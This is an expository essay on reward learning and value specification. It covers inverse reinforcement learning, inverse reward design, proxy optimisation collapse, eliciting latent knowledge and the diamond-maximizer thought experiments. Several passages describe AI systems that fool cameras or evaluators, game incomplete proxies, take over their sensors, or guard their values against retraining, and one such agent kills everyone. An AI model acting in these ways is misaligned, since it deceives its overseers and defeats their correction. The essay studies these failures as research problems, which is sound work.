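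Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, rather than from a reward, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell gave three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified the main difficulty, which is that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observed behaviour. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This picks out one reward, but a wide margin isn't evidence that the agent has those values.

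### Matching an expert without knowing the weights

Abbeel and Ng found that a machine can sometimes do as well as an expert without learning the expert's weights. Suppose a driver passes through situations s0, s1, s2 and so on, and each situation has a value w1·φ1(s) + ... + wn·φn(s). Later situations count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. A policy π is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Its value is the average, over everything that might happen, of the discounted total:

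value of π = average of [the sum over t of γ^t · (w1·φ1(st) + ... + wn·φn(st))]

The weights are constants, so they can move outside both the sum and the average:

value of π = w1·μ1(π) + ... + wn·μn(π)

Here μi(π) is the average discounted total of feature i when the driver follows π. Abbeel and Ng call these totals feature expectations. They depend only on what happens on the road, so an observer can estimate the expert's totals by watching.

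If a learner's totals are close to the expert's, its value is close to the expert's too. The two values differ by the sum of wi·(μi(learner) − μi(expert)). If every weight lies between −1 and 1, the size of this difference can't exceed the sum of the absolute gaps between the totals, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). Suppose the expert's totals are 8 for good speed and 1 for lane changes, and the learner's are 7.9 and 1.1. With weights of 1 and −1, the expert scores 7 and the learner 6.8, a gap of 0.2. No weights in the allowed range make the gap larger.

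To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with a random one and builds a collection. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights put the expert more than a small margin ahead. Some mixture of the collected policies then does almost as well as the expert under any weights of limited size, including the real ones. This works with a number of demonstrations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

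The guessed weights may look nothing like the expert's. This matters if you want to know what the driver values, rather than just get a competent driver. It also matters when conditions change, because if the learner can't match the expert's totals on a new road, it needs the expert's weights to decide which feature to give up.

### Why behaviour leaves the weights open

As with the four cakes, a ranking of options doesn't determine the sizes of the weights, but inconsistent choices narrow them down. If the assistant with weights of 3 on correctness and 1 on brevity picks a correct, long answer over a wrong, short one 88% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model the gap between the two weights is 2.

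But even a complete record of noisy choices can leave the reward undetermined. Suppose a robot starts and ends each day at its charger, and we change its reward by adding 5 points each time it enters the kitchen and subtracting 5 each time it leaves. If the robot doesn't discount later points, every route keeps its old total, so its choice of route can't show whether we made the change. This kind of change, called shaping, gives each situation an arbitrary bonus on arrival and takes it back on departure. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that when a reward depends on situations and acts, behaviour identifies it only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same result in another form. Whatever value one assigns to being in each situation, exactly one reward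 both agrees with those values and explains the agent's behaviour.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing the same agent with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if the robot starts to discount later points, the 5 points it gets for entering the kitchen outweigh the 5 it loses afterwards, and it will make detours to get them.

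A short list of features also helps, because it excludes most shaping terms. For rewards that are weighted sums, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for two sets of weights to produce the same behaviour. For an agent making one-step choices, the condition is that the difference between the two sets adds the same amount to the reward of every option in each choice. If only a zero difference meets this condition, enough demonstrations determine the weights. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. They also prove that no method can do much better in the simplest setting. The results are purely theoretical and assume that the noise in the agent's choices has a particular form.

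How quickly one can learn the weights also depends on which choices one observes. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) models two-player games and describes an algorithm that seeks out the observations most informative about the weights.

### Features that always occur together

The option A experiment, in which the right answer was always in the same place, is an extreme case of a common problem. Suppose that in an assistant's training data every correct answer cites a textbook and no wrong answer does. Correctness and citation always have the same value, so only the sum of their weights affects any comparison. If people prefer the correct answer 95% of the time, that sum is about 3, and any two weights with that sum fit the data equally well. But different pairs of weights give different predictions when a correct answer without a citation is compared with a wrong answer that has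 one.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on citation | Picks correct, cited over wrong, uncited | Picks correct, uncited over wrong, cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

More data of the same kind won't distinguish between these rows. Many fitting methods produce the third row because they penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the weight is split equally. The 1.5 on citation therefore comes from the penalty, not from anyone's preferences.

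In practice, two features rarely coincide exactly. If 10 comparisons in 1,000 separate them, the data determine both weights, but only those 10 help determine how the total is split between them. Since error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, the split will be roughly ten times as uncertain as the sum, provided that each comparison is about equally informative. A few comparisons chosen to separate the features therefore improve the estimate of the split far more than thousands in which the features coincide.

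Means and ends also tend to occur together, and the standard method of learning from comparisons can then treat a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them because she correctly believes they are good for her health. The standard method assumes that people judge only what they see in each clip of behaviour. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, the learned reward for a situation includes its prospects. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps, and the comparisons link all the situations, the method recovers exactly these prospects, up to a constant, even with unlimited data. In the umbrella example, it would put the weight on carrying an umbrella.

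A small error of this kind can be disastrous. In one example, an agent waits in a state worth 0, then passes through an unpleasant state worth −1 to reach a high-value goal, which sends it back to waiting. Suppose the goal is worth 101 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 100 points, or 1 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the unpleasant state 2 points instead of −1. Under that reward, cycling earns 1.03 per step, but staying in the unpleasant state earns 2. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there forever, and its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible. The result depends on the agent being able to repeat the unpleasant state indefinitely but reach the goal only rarely.

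### A written reward as evidence

If many weights fit the same evidence, a system could consider all of them instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir did this for demonstrations by computing how probable each possible reward is given the expert's actions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to rewards that people write themselves.

In one example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she leaves it out of the reward. A robot that optimizes this reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

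Inverse reward design treats Alice's weights as evidence about the weights she wants. It assumes that she tends to write weights that work well in the environment she had in mind:

P(written weights, given true weights) ∝ exp(β · true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β measures how good a designer she is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer, from the weights she wrote, how probable each possible set of true weights is. Because there was no lava in training, a weight of −10, 0 or +10 on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the reward she wrote is no evidence about which of these weights she wants.

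A robot that knows this can still drive into the lava. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes nine steps. If the three weights are equally likely, their average is 0, so a robot that maximises average value scores the direct route at −5 and the detour at −9, and drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case, a weight of −10. The direct route then scores −15 and the detour still scores −9, so the robot takes the detour.

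In simulation, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors always agreed about the terrain during training, but on the new map some squares registered as the target on only one of them. The robot handled this by going to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, just 50 raw measurements of each square. It still did better than the literal robot, though both did worse when Alice's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

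A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. Its caution also depends on an arbitrary reference point, which the designer has to choose, because adding a constant to a feature doesn't affect ordinary choices between routes but can change which route looks best in the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features of the training environment. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would work better than caution alone. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes another approach, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments and an algorithm infers the weights from all of them together. If one of those environments contains lava, her reward for it provides the missing evidence about lava.

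### When the list omits a feature

Inverse reward design can represent doubt about lava because some of its possible rewards penalise lava. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when a system optimises a fixed list of features that leaves something out.

In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy for their true values, which rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. The robot then increases the proxy as far as it can.

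They prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute, which would raise the proxy further. Suppose the true value is √a + √b + √c and there are 12 units to divide among a, b and c. An equal split gives the maximum, 3 × √4 = 6. A robot whose proxy leaves out c gives 6 units each to a and b and none to c, so the true value is 2 × √6, or about 4.9. The loss is moderate because c can't go below zero.

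Now suppose c can go as low as −38, like a debt, and each unit below zero subtracts one point from the true value. The robot lowers c to −38 and puts 25 units into each of a and b. Its proxy score rises from about 4.9 to 10, and the true value falls to 10 − 38 = −28.

Theorem 2 gives the general condition for this kind of collapse. The condition is that, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit within the set. If this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes true value down to any chosen level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If it fails, a robot can optimise some incomplete proxy without this result.

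The condition fails if the true value is simply a + b + c, because moving a unit from c to a leaves the total at 12 however far c falls. Collapse requires that trades which are worthwhile at first eventually stop being so, because of diminishing returns or rising costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is enough when value and cost are both sums over the attributes and each extra unit has some minimum cost. So additivity, which makes the weighted-feature format possible, does not protect against a missing feature.

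Abbeel and Ng reached a much milder conclusion. If the expert's reward contains a term that isn't on the list, their learner does worse than the expert by at most a fixed multiple of the term's largest size. The loss is limited partly because they assume the term is bounded, whereas the collapse requires that the missing feature can fall to a low value. Their learner also aims only to match the expert's totals for a and b, so it has no incentive to reduce c in order to exceed them.

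### Ways to limit the damage

An incomplete proxy can be useful if the robot stops optimising it early. If the robot starts from a split of 2, 2 and 8 and shifts resources from c to a and b, true value rises from 5.66 to 5.91 at (3, 3, 6) and 6 at (4, 4, 4), then falls to 5.89 at (5, 5, 2) and 4.90 at (6, 6, 0). The proxy rises throughout, so the robot has no signal that it has passed the best point. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general version called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, given any amount of information about the designer's values, however small, there is a proxy that, optimised to the right degree, does better than the best policy chosen without any such information. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right degree.

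Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a true gain. This is difficult because the robot has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed.

Their other remedy is to change the list as the world changes. At each stage the person finds the attributes where an extra unit of resources adds the most and the least value, and lets the robot trade those two while the rest stay fixed. The robot starts from (a, b, c) = (9, 2, 1), worth 5.41, and first trades a against c to reach (5, 2, 5), worth 5.89. Trading a against b then gives (3.5, 3.5, 5), worth 5.98, and further rounds approach 6. The robot's proxy never has to include every attribute, but the person must notice which one has become scarce. If the robot doesn't hold the other attributes fixed, the person also has to step in before it changes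 the world too much. If it may also waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Uncertainty over the weights helps if the missing feature is at least among the candidates. A robot that gives some probability to a large weight on c and plans for the worst case won't run up the debt. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar worst-case method to training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

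### Complete lists with wrong weights

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which proxies that respond to every attribute still lead to catastrophe, so listing every attribute, a natural response to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, can also fail. They were following up Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covered only proxies that ignore some attributes completely.

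The debt example shows how a complete list can fail. If the robot has the right formula for all three attributes, but c's contribution is multiplied by 0.1, it borrows exactly 38 units even if it could borrow more, and the true value is again −28. With a factor of 0.5, it borrows nothing and chooses about 5.3, 5.3 and 1.3, for a true value of 5.8 out of a possible 6. So a complete list can work despite considerable errors in its weights, but past a certain point the outcome changes abruptly. Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but not that a reasonable learning method would produce one.

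They also have a theorem about worlds with finitely many states. If people consider no state perfect, then a system that may disagree with them about even one state may be catastrophic. In their example, two trains approach a junction. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both go straight, 0.7 if only train 2 turns, 0.4 if only train 1 turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A system can agree with the first three ratings but rate the crash 1.0, and a powerful optimiser will then cause the crash.

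The weighted-feature format makes this error harder. Suppose the system starts from 0.9 and has one weight for each train turning. Agreement on the first three states requires weights of −0.5 for train 1 and −0.2 for train 2, so the system values the crash at 0.2. That isn't quite right, but the system still prefers both trains to go straight. To value the crash at 1.0, it would need a separate feature for "both trains turn" with a weight of 0.8. Each feature added for a combination of properties allows an isolated error of this kind.

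The same consideration limits a pessimistic result from Marklund and colleagues' 2026 paper. They ask how much information about a designer's values a reward must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. Their lower bound is a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, divided by the chance that a capable system could bring about any given outcome. If an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, safety requires 0.5 and that chance is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is less than a third of a megabyte, but they expect realistic figures to be impractically large. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole record of future events, which could take terabytes to specify, and the reward might have to cover millions or billions of such records.

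The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. A relaxed version groups outcomes that have the same value, but still assumes the groups are independent. Weights on shared features violate that assumption, because learning how much flattery counts in one answer gives information about the value of every other answer that flatters. Ten weights at ten bits each take 100 bits and fix the value of all 1,024 combinations of ten properties. This shorter description works only if the designer's values are a weighted sum of a few features that the system can recognise in situations it hasn't been shown.

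## Thought experiments on finding the right concept inside a learned model

A system with the right weights can still do the wrong thing if its features represent the wrong properties. The diamond maximizer isolates this problem. It is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a wiki about AI alignment, uses diamond because it has a crisp definition: carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. In the weighted-feature format, the agent's values are V(x) = w·φ(x), where φ counts these atoms. With only one feature there is nothing to trade off, so any positive weight leads to the same choices, and if the agent sets out to make something other than diamond, the fault is in φ.

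### Carbon in the world and carbon in the model

Designers who try to write this φ may not know what the world is made of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by quarks, but quarks may turn out to have parts too. Even if they knew what the world is made of, they might not know how the agent represents it. A chemist who knows exactly what diamond is could inspect the agent's memory and have no idea which numbers stand for diamond.

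The difficulty of representation is clearest in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computer program that might explain what it senses. If AIXI has a webcam, its designers know that each program's output is a prediction of the webcam's signal. They don't know what anything inside the program means, even if it contains a model of every atom. So they can give AIXI a goal about the signal, but not one about real diamonds. An agent that values pictures of diamonds can take control of the webcam and show itself those pictures.

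Designers could instead restrict the agent to a format they can read. Suppose it considers only worlds of classical, indivisible atoms, and stores each atom as a number for its element followed by a list of its neighbours. Then φ counts the carbon atoms whose lists contain exactly four other carbon atoms. This would work if the world were made of classical atoms, but in our world the agent will find evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. The simplest explanation it can represent is a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do, but φ would not count the real diamonds in our world.

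A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons and keep counting them. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it, though de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a procedure for simple models. An agent may need to rebind its values long before any discovery in physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would be enough to break the old φ.

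Rebinding also raises questions that didn't arise under the old definition. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who values persons, and then learns that minds have parts, must decide how to value an animal that has only some of those parts, and knowing all the facts about the animal's brain doesn't settle this. The agent could ask its programmers, but its concept of a programmer may also refer to classical atoms, and then it would have to rebind that concept before it could find them.

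One suggested remedy is to give the agent a model whose categories people can read, and then search it for whatever has the structure of diamond or whatever causes photographs of diamonds. A program that did this search reliably could repeat it each time the model changed.

A commenter on the article objects that the problem comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, which the commenter says everyone agrees is hopeless for realistic goals. A system that has to learn what a programmer is could repeat the same learning process after its model of physics changes. This objection fits language models well, since nobody writes their concepts by hand. But it leaves open whether the concept a system learns is the one people had in mind, and the commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world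 is a problem.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that learning the concepts from people is hard because people value many things they can't observe. Most of what people care about, such as whether a stranger is happy, is a latent variable, meaning something they infer using a model of the world rather than observe directly. People also care about the variable's actual value and not just their estimate of it, so they want the stranger to be happy and not merely look happy.

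Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but no picture shows it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. They rank worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. A large negative weight on "mass graves appear in the news" fits these rankings, but a system with that weight would prefer unreported killings to reported ones. Asking the person to rank the system's actions instead would help only if they could predict the consequences. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

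Behaviour leaves out even more of a person's values. If those values are a sum of terms and a decision affects only one term, the person can compare the options on that term and ignore the rest. This lets someone with a limited mind have values about the whole world, but their choices then carry no information about the terms those choices never affect. For example, someone may care about people they will never meet or influence, and no record of their choices would show how much.

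Some latent variables in a person's model correspond to nothing in the world. If a person wants ghosts to be happy, a system that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions, while a system that keeps its own model will have no ghosts in it and so no φ for their happiness. Other variables clearly correspond to something. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about the others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. Wentworth concludes that the conceptual difficulty is in the pointers from a person's model to the world and not in the values themselves, which in the weighted-feature format means that the features are harder to specify than the weights.

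A reviewer of the essay adds that people don't have a fixed model of the world either. They learn, so their values must already apply to every model they might come to accept. This makes the ghosts less paradoxical, but it doesn't explain how the same values can apply to all those models.

### What the system represents and what a person would believe

Even if the right variable exists inside a system, a readout trained on human judgments may track something else. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery by searching for sequences of actions whose results look good on camera, using a predictor, a network that forecasts what the camera will show. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of these would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing image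 of it in front of the lens. If the predictor forecasts that image because of the tampering, something in its internal state must reflect the tampering.

The designers therefore train a reporter, an additional component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. In effect, the reporter computes a φ. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to judge, and at least two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly:

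- The direct translator uses what the predictor represents about the room. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The two disagree when a theft leaves no visible trace, and those cases can't be in the training data because nobody can label them. If people mislabel some of the easy cases, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. A system that plans with the human simulator's φ can raise its score by fooling the camera. The question-answering assistant with a weight of 3 on correctness has the same problem. If its correctness feature came from human labels, the feature may track whether a person would judge an answer correct, and the weight then rewards persuasive errors.

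Christiano and colleagues consider ways of penalising the human simulator and look for a counterexample to each. One way is to penalise complexity, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason and so seems more complex than the translator. This can fail because the size of that model is fixed, while the translator gets longer as the predictor's ontology moves away from ours. If the predictor represented only physical fields, the translator might need an enormous formula to report how many people are in a room.

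Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on later stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor has to compute whether there is a theft before it can compute what the video shows. A counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute that people will see nothing wrong before it computes whether the theft happens, so a reporter penalised for using later stages answers that the diamond is safe. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since only the translator distinguishes situations that look the same on camera, but a bad reporter can pass that test by varying its answers at random.

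These counterexamples come from a deliberately demanding method that rejects a proposal if it would fail in even one conceivable system, so they don't show that training usually produces the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier mismatch than a shift from atoms to fields. Part of a network's computation may have no short explanation in human terms, which would make direct translation hard to find and recognise.

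### Whether different learners form the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if people and machines tended to arrive at the same concepts on their own. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that they do. For most systems, only a small summary of what goes on inside matters to things far away. The hypothesis is that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. If so, a capable network probably already has a concept of diamond.

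*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result of this kind for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X1 and X2, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy mediation, which means that once the variable is known, X1 gives no further information about X2. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either X1 or X2 alone is enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. One can work it out from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other.

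The theorem is that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If each portion of gas determines the temperature on its own, the two portions share that information, and mediation requires Bob's variable to contain everything they share. So Bob's variable must determine the temperature too. In the other direction, Bob could use X1 or X2 as his variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if it can be worked out from X1 alone and from X2 alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do.

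In the weighted-feature format, some features would then be certain to have a counterpart in the system's ontology. But natural latents don't exist for every pair of observables, and the theorem covers only observables about which the two agents make the same predictions. It also proves that a translation exists without showing how to find it, so a designer can't use the theorem to check whether a given reporter is the direct translator.

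Wentworth and Lorell think concepts mostly converge in practice. Young children learn a word from a handful of examples, which they couldn't do unless they had already narrowed down what it might mean. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and researchers have merged separately trained networks. Measurements of learned features can test this convergence more directly.

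Several comments on Wentworth's proposal argue that even people, who have nearly identical brains, form different concepts when they have different tasks. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes entirely imaginary. American law held that a landowner owned everything above the land to an indefinite height, until aircraft made that concept inconvenient. One commenter distinguishes the claim that useful summaries exist from the stronger claim that there is only one natural set of them. The stronger claim, if true, would make alignment much easier. Another commenter expects more convergence on "tree" than on "justice", which probably depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history as well as on the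 environment.

In reply, Wentworth grants that different minds use different abstractions, since people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But he claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so there aren't countless slightly different concepts of snow, and pointing approximately at one is enough to identify it. He also thinks concepts survive discoveries better than the diamond maximizer suggests. When people found that wood consists of cells, they didn't conclude that the things in the forest weren't trees.

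How much disagreement remains may depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that a more advanced system will keep familiar concepts for things like dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than to use the features people use. This argument applies less to concepts in physics and mathematics, which people themselves keep replacing with better ones, and to concepts invented for a purpose, such as a pawn in chess, which nobody would need without the game. A feature such as "contains a diamond" would then be fairly safe, and one taken from a scientific theory less so. Correctness and flattery are harder to place. The hypothesis is about features, not weights, so two systems could share a concept of pain and weigh it in opposite directions.

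### Attaching value to a concept the system already has

If a network has learned the right concept, designers may be able to give that concept a weight without defining it. Human motivation seems to work somewhat like this. Someone in debt can find the thought of being debt-free appealing, and the appeal helps them plan and act, even though they have never written a utility function. Psychologists call the positive or negative quality of a thought its valence.

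One proposal for building the same thing into an AI system starts by showing it many videos. People mark the moments that show human flourishing, or in which someone says "human flourishing". These labels train a component to recognise flourishing from the system's own thoughts. The hope is that the component will learn to respond to the concept of flourishing in the system's world model, if there is one. The system is then rewarded in proportion to how strongly each thought activates the component. The proposal's own advocate considers it a lousy method with some chance of working after much more thought. The component may not recognise flourishing once the system has thoughts unlike any it had during the videos.

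Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes in more detail how values might form around a concept during training. A network first acquires a concept of diamond by predicting a great deal of data and imitating people. It then controls a robot that gets reward for approaching diamonds. The trainers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, a chair or a shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching those. Because the concept of diamond separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, training should strengthen something like "if a diamond is near, go to it". The network then trains on harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, each with a diamond at the end, and the simple habit develops into planning.

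The agent in this story steers towards typical diamonds, using the same concept of a diamond that it uses to predict the world, so nobody has to specify how pure a diamond must be or whether carbon-14 counts. Once the agent can think about its own training, it protects its existing value by avoiding changes that would lead to fewer diamonds. Turner expects the agent to have other values as well, and he isn't trying to build a maximizer, which he considers a badly chosen problem. The story also isn't a plan for a safe system, since the agent kills everyone in the course of making diamonds.

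Nate Soares replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* that he expects such training to produce a mixture of motives. Some might be for glittering things, stones with a particular cut or being close to diamonds, and others would help the agent to think. When the agent reflects on conflicts between these motives, the result will depend on how it happens to resolve them, and the strongest motive needn't win. The world that best satisfies its remaining values may be full of something that isn't diamond. Turner agrees that the right value may fail to form, and calls this a main way the story could go wrong. But if the agent does value diamonds strongly when it reflects, he sees no reason for it to accept a plan that it expects to produce none.

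Commenters look for evidence in humans, whose evolved drives used to lead reliably to children. One points out that many people still want children despite contraception and education. Another answers that wealth and education tend to go with smaller families, and that a population whose birth rate stays below replacement eventually dies out. The example supports both the view that a value can partly survive and the view that it erodes as people get more options.

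A concept can also be good enough for ordinary use but fail under strong optimisation. Suppose an agent's φ correctly measures the diamond in all but one of a million possible plans. The exception is a plan to make a convincing imitation, which gets the highest score. An agent that picks the best of ten random plans will choose the imitation about once in 100,000 decisions, while an agent that searches all million will choose it every time.

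Turner doubts that an agent would look for ways to fool its own concepts. A person who wants to spend time with friends doesn't search for the plan that would most convince them they were doing so, because they can foresee that it might lead to daydreaming alone. This is a good answer when the agent can foresee the deception and its concept distinguishes the two outcomes. It doesn't help if the imitation fits the agent's concept of diamond, because the agent then foresees the outcome accurately and approves of it.

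A long comment on Turner's post points out that his story also assumes that what a network learns early shapes what it learns later. The commenter suspects that this effect fades in very large networks, where each update is small and training may come closer to weighing all the possible explanations of the reward at once. Turner replies that reinforcement learning strengthens only what the agent actually tries, and doesn't just find whatever policy earns the most reward. Brown and Young's maze agents kept valuing what they had first learned to value, which fits Turner's view, but they were far simpler than the agent in his story. *Shard theory alignment requires magic* adds that the desired value must form before the agent can lock its values in, and that researchers may not learn how to arrange this soon enough.

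Language models make part of the problem look easier. A commenter on Soares's reply notes that GPT-4 can define diamond and describe its crystal structure, uses and price. The commenter argues that such a dense network of facts would fit another ontology in only one way, much as the Rosetta Stone made it possible to match one script to another. This is a reasonable argument that the model contains a findable concept of diamond, but the commenter concedes that it doesn't show how to make a system pursue diamonds rather than its own estimate of them.

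### Whether a safe search for concepts needs our values

Another argument is that no automatic method could find concepts safely unless it already had information about what people value. In this argument, the method receives a trained predictor and the answers to a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", for a set of easy cases that people can judge perfectly. It must produce a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no, though the reporter may answer no when the truth is yes. The reporter must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

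A method that meets these modest-sounding requirements can be used repeatedly. If the reporter outputs yes in a new case, the answer is certainly right, so one can add the case to the easy set, train a new predictor and look for a new reporter. Several such reporters can also be combined to output yes whenever any of them does, and the combination will never output yes wrongly. If a suitable predictor always exists while cases remain, the process can stop only once every case is answered correctly, but the argument doesn't prove that it ever reaches that point.

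Suppose an operation turns a dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not want the method to extend "healthy" to this dog. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original, and so is a dog that has merely turned around. Deciding which changes matter seems to require information about what people want from dogs and from diamonds, but the easy cases contained only factual answers. The method could be designed to give no answer in unfamiliar cases, but identifying which cases are too unfamiliar seems to require the same information. This is an informal argument that no finite set of easy answers can be enough. It doesn't rule out having people study a network piece by piece and decide for themselves how to extend their concepts.

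The most direct objection is that the argument begins with questions that have definite answers but ends with cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in those cases. A system whose goal is to keep the diamond safe could choose a plan under which it clearly is, without needing a verdict on a diamond that someone has taken apart and rebuilt. Defenders of the argument reply that recognising ambiguity is the hard part, since the mirror-image dog looks healthy.

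Another objection is to the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists. This assumption gets stronger as the set of cases grows. For a set that includes the mirror-image dog, it already implies that some predictor computes nearly what people want to know. The information about values may therefore come from the assumption rather than from the easy answers.

A real language model learns from a vast amount of writing about what people want from their pets, as well as about biochemistry, so its predictor has plenty of information about values even if the labelled cases contain little. The designers still have to extract that information, and a reporter trained on easy cases may give them only what a person would have believed about the dog.

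## Mathematics of carrying weights from one ontology to another

Suppose an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its goal defines in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can't plan until it translates the goal. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent that values only its own sensor readings never has one, because every new model still predicts those readings. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because such an agent, like the one that valued pictures of diamonds, may manipulate its sensors.

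Unlike the diamond maximizer that could only represent classical atoms, De Blanc's agent has two complete models of the world. Its programmers understood the old model well enough to assign a value to every state, and the new model describes the world better. The task is to work out a value for every state of the new model.

### Matching two models by how they behave

De Blanc uses finite state models, in which the world is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the new state.

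His procedure looks for a map F from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so F(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

new value of s = the sum over old states o of F(o | s) · old value of o

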